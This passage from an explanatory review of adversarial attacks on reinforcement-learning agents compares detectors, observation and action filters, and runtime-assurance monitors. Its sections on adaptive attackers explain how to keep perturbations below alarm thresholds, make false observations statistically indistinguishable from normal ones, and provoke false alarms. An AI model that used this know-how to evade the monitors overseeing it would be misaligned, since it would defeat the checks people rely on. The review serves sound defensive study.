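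The AdvEx-RL paper compares its method with seven others in tasks where an agent must reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. The attacks perturbed the agent's actions, at random or in a deliberately harmful way, and some tests also changed the environment's dynamics. None of the main tests perturbed observations. An observation attack could be harder to stop because it might mislead the task policy, the cost estimate and the safety policy at the same time.

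Over 100 test episodes per condition, AdvEx-RL's safety score stayed above 75% and was higher than the other methods' scores. The score measures how much of the maximum episode length passes before a violation, so it does not give the losing rate. An agent would score 75% if it crashed three quarters of the way through every episode, or if it crashed immediately in a quarter of episodes and never in the others.

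Switching back and forth can also trap the agent. The safety policy may move it away from an obstacle, and the task policy may then return it to the same place. Rahman and colleagues call this a deadlock, and they found none in 100,000 test episodes. They suggest that a deadlock can be an acceptable temporary solution for an expensive robot waiting for help, but it would not be acceptable for an aircraft with little fuel.

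### Correcting the input or overriding the action

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares changing an agent's observations with overriding its actions. The learned policy keeps small delivery drones apart on fixed routes by telling each one to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The simulated drones fly at 7.5 to 36 metres a second, so they cannot stop in the air. Each relies on satellite navigation and on the positions that nearby drones broadcast.

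The disturbance was adversarial, although it was a mathematical model and not a real attack on satellite signals. Each drone received a mixture of the true state, s, and a false one, ξ:

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ

The false state could differ from the true one by up to 60 metres in each direction and 2 metres a second in speed. The simulated attacker chose the false state to hide danger by making drones appear further apart and less likely to converge. R is the severity of the degradation, from 0 for accurate readings to 1 for completely false ones.

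The system had no attack detector, and its safety filters were always on. The filters first calculated the most dangerous situation consistent with the readings, given an assumed maximum severity, R_max. At R_max = 0.7, each position could be wrong by up to 0.7 × 60, or 42 metres. If two drones appeared to be 180 metres apart along one axis, the true distance could be as little as 180 − 2 × 42, or 96 metres.

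The observation filter gave this worst case to the policy, which chose an action as usual. A denoiser would instead try to recover the most likely true observation. The action filter let the policy choose an action from the original readings, then replaced that action if it failed a safety condition. The filter checked this condition one second ahead, using the worst-case distance and closing speed.

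Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes per setting, with about 65 drones in each episode. They counted a violation, which they call a near mid-air collision, whenever two drones came within 100 metres. The table shows violations per episode with and without the observation filter, at R_max = 0.7.

| Severity, R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
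| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over the severity levels, the filter reduced violations from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode and raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 metres. The action filter made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, while the action filter considered only the next step and interrupted those manoeuvres. At least one action almost always met the condition, so a lack of safe options does not explain the result.

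The comparison does not show that overriding actions is generally a bad idea. The engineers wrote this safety condition by hand and added it to a policy that had trained without it, and the filter had only three actions to choose from. An action filter can also have a formal guarantee, whereas an observation filter works only if the policy responds well to the danger it is shown.

When navigation was accurate, violations rose with the observation filter from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, or from two to eight in 100 episodes. A difference this large would occur about one time in nine if the true rates were equal. But the rate without degradation also exceeded that of the unfiltered policy at R_max = 1.0, so the increase is probably real. The filter may also delay flights by making drones slow down unnecessarily, but Zongo and Wei did not measure this.

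At a severity of 0.50, the filter prevents 0.30 violations per episode, but it adds 0.06 per episode when there is no degradation. Leaving it on all the time therefore reduces violations only if at least one episode in six is degraded to that level. A detector could avoid many of the added violations by switching the filter on only when the readings looked suspicious, but the experiment did not test this.

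The filter's protection also depends on its assumptions about the attacker. With R_max set to 0.1, violations remained high once the true severity reached 0.25. The drones also treated their heading readings as reliable, so an attacker who could falsify them might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing.

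## Attackers who know about the detector

Zongo and Wei's filter protected the drones only while the attack stayed within the severity they had assumed. Detectors also depend on assumptions about the attacker, and an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, can try to exploit those assumptions. The attacker may want to avoid an alarm, so that the agent loses before the defender responds, or to provoke one, so that the response itself stops the agent from finishing its task.

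### What AD³ and Visual Foresight assume

Tekgul and colleagues designed AD³ for attacks that perturb observations throughout an episode. They acknowledge that an attacker could evade detection by perturbing fewer steps, or by perturbing only a few to lure the agent into a chosen state. They argue that attacking less often does less harm, but they do not measure this. They leave luring attacks to future work.

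Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the policy's weights but does not know that Visual Foresight is in use. They call defence against adaptive attackers an open problem, and they discuss two possible attacks on the frame predictor without testing either.

An attacker who knows about the detector can start early enough to corrupt the frames that the predictor uses. Lin and colleagues argue that this forces the attacker to perturb more steps than the attack itself needs, which makes the attack easier to detect. The attacker may need few extra steps, though, because the predictor in Tekgul and colleagues' version uses only three earlier frames, and an attacker who already perturbs every frame needs no extra steps.

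In the other, the attacker makes the predictor produce a frame that misleads the policy. Lin and colleagues knew of no frame predictor that could do this. But OSFW and OSFW(U), which add the same perturbation to every stack of frames, may have had this effect in Pong, where the agent with Visual Foresight lost every game under either attack. Neither attack uses any knowledge of Visual Foresight, so an adaptive attacker could do at least that much harm by choosing one of them.

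If the predictor stays accurate, an adaptive attacker can reverse the agent's close decisions without setting off the alarm, but not its strong preferences. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5 and the predicted frame gives "up", "down" and "stay" probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. A perturbation that swaps the first two probabilities reverses the agent's choice, but the distance D is only 0.10, so there is no alarm. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, making "down" the favourite requires a D of at least 0.70, which sets off the alarm. This limits the damage, because a wrong action usually does more harm when the preference is strong.

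### Whether attacking less often does less harm

AD³'s argument is reasonable when every step matters about equally, but it fails when a few steps decide the outcome. Suppose ten wrong actions in a 1,000-step drive always cause a crash. In the earlier AD³ example, the agent follows "up" with "up" 90% of the time normally and 50% of the time under attack. If the attack affects only 1% of the actions, the overall share falls to 89.6%. The divergence is then about 0.0001 nats, which is less than a twentieth of the value for the clean episode in that example.

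Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT-O, a diffusion-guided attack that gives the agent realistic images in which something important has changed, such as a missing pedestrian. They ran the attack either at every step or at no more than a quarter of the steps, choosing those where the agent's estimated values for its best and worst actions were far apart. The table shows average returns over ten runs for an undefended DQN agent and for one with DMBP, the diffusion-based predictor described earlier.

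| Task | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, every step | Undefended, quarter of steps | DMBP, every step | DMBP, quarter of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −14.0 | −9.8 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |
| Doom (a shooting game) | 75.4 | −354.0 | 55.0 | −184.8 | 65.4 |
| AirSim (a driving simulator) | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 22.8 |

In Freeway and Doom, attacking less often did much less harm, as Tekgul and colleagues expected. In Pong, however, the undefended agent still lost every game by about 21 points, so their expectation failed in the game where AD³ detected every attack it was tested against. Sun and colleagues did not test AD³ against the less frequent attack, so these results do not show whether AD³ would have missed it.

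A second version, SHIFT-I, also reduced the undefended agent's return in Pong to −21 when tested at a quarter of the steps. This is not a fair test of a less frequent attack, because SHIFT-I still shows the agent false images at the steps in between.

Xiong and colleagues give further evidence that an attacker can be selective. They tuned their attackers to perturb as few steps as possible while lowering the return about as much as earlier attacks did.

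### An adaptive attack on detect-and-denoise

Xiong and colleagues are among the few who tested a detector combined with a repair step, in this case a denoiser, against adaptive attackers. The attackers had access to both the detector and the denoiser, and tried to fool the detector while misleading the denoiser and the policy together.

The table compares each adaptive attack with the version that ignores the defence. The third column gives the range of changes in return across the four attacks. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the lowest return if the attacker can choose any of the eight attacks.

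| Task | Agent | Change in return | Lowest return, attacker unaware | Lowest return, all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3 | +4% to +63% | 2219 | 2219 |
| Hopper | PPO | −18% to −11% | 2615 | about 2200 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 0% to +19% | 4005 | 4005 |
| Walker2d | PPO | −18% to +17% | 1393 | about 1170 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | −14% to +8% | 8174 | about 7690 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | −23% to +20% | 3765 | 3765 |
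| Ant | TD3 | −28% to −14% | 2137 | about 1770 |
| Ant | PPO | −24% to +40% | 1042 | 1042 |
| Humanoid | TD3 | −6% to +28% | 4042 | 4042 |
| Humanoid | PPO | +1% to +28% | 1695 | 1695 |

The largest fall in return was 28%, from 3516 to about 2530, for the TD3 agent on Ant under the opposite attack. This agent did worse under the ordinary Q-function attack, where it earned 2137. The attacker's knowledge of the defence lowered the worst-case return for only four of the ten agents, and by no more than 17%.

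The return rose in 23 of the 40 comparisons, so the attacks may not have been as strong as they could have been. The defence may therefore be less effective than these good results suggest.

### Why a rise in return suggests a weak attack

An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack is at least as harmful as the best ordinary one. If the agent's return is higher under an adaptive attack than under the ordinary one, by more than chance would explain, then that adaptive attack was not the best one available.

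The clearest case is the TD3 agent on Hopper, whose return fell to 2219 under the ordinary opposite attack. Under the adaptive version, its return was 63% higher, at about 3600, which is slightly more than the 3506 the defended agent earned with no attack. The adaptive attack apparently did no harm, so a real attacker would have kept using the ordinary one.

Xiong and colleagues say the rises occur because the detector and denoiser are partly random and the attacker has to fool the detector and the policy at once. Both factors make an effective perturbation harder to find, but one may still exist.

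The published formula for the adaptive attack gives another reason for doubt. The detector raises an alarm when its reconstruction is more than a threshold, C, away from the observation it received, so an attacker who wants to avoid an alarm should keep the two close together. But the formula, which is in the paper's appendix, rewards the attacker for moving the reconstruction away from the true observation. The received observation is within ε of the true one, so a reconstruction more than C + ε from the true observation always sets off the alarm.

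For example, let ε be 0.075 and C be 0.1 (an invented figure). If the attacker moves the reconstruction 0.2 from the true observation, it is at least 0.125 from the received one, which exceeds C and triggers the alarm. The main text describes the aim correctly, so the appendix may contain a misprint. If the experiment used the printed formula, the attackers were partly increasing their own chance of being detected. Xiong and colleagues report returns for these tests but not how often the attackers escaped detection, which would help show which formula they used.

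Image-classification defences have repeatedly failed against attacks designed to defeat them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the developers of those defences had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the evaluator tailored the attack to that defence and investigated why the attack failed.

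The same reasoning applies to Visual Foresight in Pong, where the defended agent's return under UAP-S rose from 0.7 to 9.4 when the perturbation bound doubled. An attacker with the larger bound could still use the smaller perturbation, so the 9.4 overstates how well the defence would do against an attacker who chose the perturbation size to counter Visual Foresight.

### The trade-off between harm and detectability

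Bounding the size of a perturbation does not limit how much evidence it leaves. *Balancing Detectability and Performance of Attacks on the Control Channel of Markov Decision Processes* (Alessio Russo and Alexandre Proutiere, 2022) instead uses information theory to measure how detectable an attack is. The paper covers attacks that alter the agent's commands before they reach the environment, and analyses how much harm the attacker must give up to remain hard to detect.

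To illustrate the trade-off for observations, suppose a delivery robot reads a label for each parcel. The label sends the robot to the left door for 90% of parcels and to the right door for 10%. An attacker can change what the robot reads, and the losing outcome is a delivery to the wrong door. The detector receives only the readings.

If the attacker reverses every reading, every delivery goes wrong, but 90% of the readings indicate the right-hand door, and the detector soon flags the attack. A more careful attacker reverses all the "right" readings and just enough "left" readings to keep the proportions normal. One delivery in five then goes wrong, and the readings contain no sign of an attack.

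The table estimates the detection delay from the quickest-change formula given earlier, for a detector with one false alarm per thousand deliveries.

| Losing rate under attack | Readings that indicate "right" | Evidence per delivery | Deliveries before an alarm | Wrong deliveries by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0 nats | No limit | No limit |
| 40% | 30% | 0.15 nats | About 45 | About 18 |
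| 60% | 50% | 0.51 nats | About 14 | About 8 |
| 100% | 90% | 1.76 nats | About 4 | About 4 |

The attack that does the most harm per delivery does the least harm before the alarm, so a patient attacker can cause more losses in total by making each one less likely. No detector that sees only these readings can do better than chance against the attack in the first row. Customer complaints would reveal that attack quickly, so a defender can gain more from a new source of evidence than from a better analysis of the readings.

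Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues developed attacks of this kind in *Illusory Attacks* (2024). According to Sun and colleagues, the sequence of false observations must follow the same probability distribution as a normal sequence. Franzmeyer and colleagues found their attacks harder to detect than earlier ones, both for automated detectors and for participants in a small human study. Sun and colleagues point out that the method does not extend to agents that observe images.

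### Realistic false images

Sun and colleagues designed SHIFT to apply this kind of deception to images. Their attacker knows the agent's policy and every defence in use, and sees the true state of the environment at every step.

They identify three properties that an attacker would like false images to have:

- The images change the meaning of the scene, for example by removing a pedestrian.
- Each image is a possible continuation of what the agent has already seen.
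- The images stay close to what is really happening.

No existing attack fully achieves all three. Faint pixel perturbations stay close to the true scene but rarely change its meaning. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and otherwise stays close to the true scene, but an object may suddenly vanish. SHIFT-I builds a consistent imaginary sequence, for example showing that the car has already passed the crossing, but the sequence drifts from reality. Sun and colleagues note that a single true observation could expose the attack if the agent received one in time.

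They test whether an image looks suspicious mainly by measuring how badly an autoencoder trained on normal images reconstructs it. The table shows results in Freeway against Sun and Zheng's diffusion-based defence. PGD and PA-AD are the pixel attacks described earlier, with their perturbation bounds.

| Attack | Return | Actions changed | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 |
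| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 |

Both versions of SHIFT did more harm than the pixel attacks and were harder to detect with the autoencoder. But this comparison favours SHIFT, because it uses the same kind of autoencoder to make its images more realistic. A detector that the attacker had not prepared for might do better.

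Sun and colleagues cite neither AD³ nor Visual Foresight. They report that SHIFT-O changed 22.8% of the agent's actions. AD³ might miss this attack, because the attacks it missed in Freeway also changed a low share of actions (20–30% in some episodes). SHIFT-I should be easier to detect because it changed more than half of the actions.

Visual Foresight should detect when an attacker erases a pedestrian from the images, because its predicted frame would still include the pedestrian. But the warning might be brief. After a few false frames, the predictor's history would no longer contain the pedestrian, and its predictions would match the attacker's images. A defender who waited for several alarms in a row could therefore miss the warning.

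### Provoking alarms

If the response to an alarm is itself harmful, an attacker can do damage just by setting off the alarm. In the Pong experiment, for example, the defender suspended every attacked game, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from winning would have succeeded. Security engineers call this denial of service, because the attacker makes a system unavailable without taking control of it.

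An attacker can trigger some detectors more easily than others. A detector that examines observations may react to a disturbance that would not change the agent's behaviour. AD³ reacts only to unusual sequences of actions, so the attacker has to change what the agent does. In Tekgul and colleagues' experiments, random noise barely reduced the agents' returns, so noise alone might not trigger AD³.

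Provoked alarms also make stopping less worthwhile. For the warehouse vehicle described earlier, stopping is worthwhile if at least about 1 alarm in 46 is real. Suppose an attacker provokes 45 harmless alarms for every real attack. Stopping for all 46, at $150 each, costs $6,900, which is the average cost of the collisions if the vehicle never stopped, so the attacker causes the same loss without a collision. If the defender starts to ignore alarms instead, the next real attack is more likely to succeed.

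The attacker gains little from a milder response, such as replacing one observation with a denoised version. Each alarm is also a risk to the attacker, because it may lead the operator to investigate.

An attacker may not need false data. Al-Eryani gives the example of phones in a mobile network that create a real overload and report it truthfully. Their messages pass every authenticity check because they are genuine. Similarly, a person can make a driverless car stop by stepping in front of it, even though the car's sensors and monitor are working correctly.

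### How many corrupted sensors a monitor can tolerate

Attackers who control enough of a monitor's sensors can both hide real danger and trigger false alarms. Al-Eryani derives a condition under which a monitor can resist both. The work is a single-author theoretical preprint with examples from radio networks, but the mathematics applies to any system with linear dynamics.

The monitor is part of a runtime-assurance system, in which a verified fallback controller takes over from a learned one when the system nears danger. The attacker can send arbitrary values on q of the monitor's measurement channels and can also influence the learned controller. The monitor should switch to the fallback only when the system has actually left a specified region, called the trigger set.

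Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the system is "2q-sparse observable", meaning that any 2q channels can be removed and the history of readings from the rest still determines the system's state. The proof assumes noiseless measurements and a fallback that takes over without delay.

The condition is easiest to see when all the sensors measure the same quantity directly. Suppose a car has two speed sensors and an attacker may control one of them. If they read 30 and 50 km/h, the monitor cannot determine which reading is false. If a third sensor also reads 30, the speed must be 30, because at most one reading is false. In general, recovering the true speed when up to q sensors may be corrupted requires 2q + 1 sensors.

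The factor of two arises because the monitor must rule out a false explanation as well as find the true one. If an attacker controls two of four sensors and the four read 30, 30, 50 and 50, either pair could be the corrupted one.

A monitor's tolerance for corrupted sensors depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. Suppose a drone has one altimeter and two vertical-speed sensors. If an attacker controls the altimeter, the monitor cannot determine the drone's height from the other two sensors, so it cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor. With three altimeters it could tolerate one, because it could also calculate vertical speed from changes in height.

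But the monitor may not need the full state. If safety depends only on how fast the drone descends, the original three sensors are enough, because vertical speed can be determined from any one of them. Al-Eryani proves a weaker condition for such cases. In a simulated network of six cells with eight measurement channels, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it needed the load of every cell, two if safety depended on one cell, and three if it depended only on the total load.

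Sensors that the attacker cannot reach help even more. If these trusted sensors alone can determine the state, the system can tolerate false readings from all the others. In Al-Eryani's work, adding a third trusted counter raised the number of corrupted channels the network could tolerate from two to six. With two trusted counters, the network tolerated two corrupted channels if the counters were next to each other but only one if they were far apart.

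Al-Eryani found that an error of a fraction of a percent in the system model could change the calculated tolerance by a factor of three. Real sensors also have noise, which lets an attacker hide small false readings among ordinary errors. With noise, the condition is still necessary for a guarantee, but no longer sufficient.

### When the attacker controls too many sensors

When the condition is not met, a safe state and a dangerous one may both fit the monitor's readings. The monitor must then risk either missing a real danger or interrupting a safe system. More computing power or training data does not help it tell the two states apart.

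Al-Eryani simulated several monitors under one such attack. The system is safe while its largest deviation stays below 1.

| How the monitor treats ambiguous readings | Largest deviation | When the fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the state the attacker prefers | 52.9 | Never |
| Switches because they are ambiguous | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Switches when the worst possible state is near danger | 0.580 | Step 13 |
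| Uses a standard least-squares estimate | 0.770 | Step 14 |

Only the first monitor let the system become unsafe. The least-squares monitor underestimated the danger but still switched in time. Failing the condition means that the monitor has no guarantee, though some attacks may still fail. In some systems the attacker cannot reach the hidden dangerous state, because the learned controller has too few ways to influence the system.

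Al-Eryani considers the third monitor the best compromise. It stays safe because it always checks the worst state that fits the readings, and it interrupts the system less readily than the second. But an attacker can still force it to switch. In the example with two speed sensors and a limit of 40 km/h, the attacker could make this monitor slow the car down at any time with a single false reading of 50.

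When the condition is met, false readings can't force a switch. An attacker who influences the learned controller can still drive the system to the edge of the trigger set, where the monitor has to hand over control because the danger is real.

A Pong agent's only input is the screen, and the attacker can alter all of it, so no monitor that relies only on the screen can meet the condition. The detectors for Pong work because the attacks in those experiments are faint or leave a pattern in the agent's actions. An attack that replaces the whole screen with a plausible image need not have either property.
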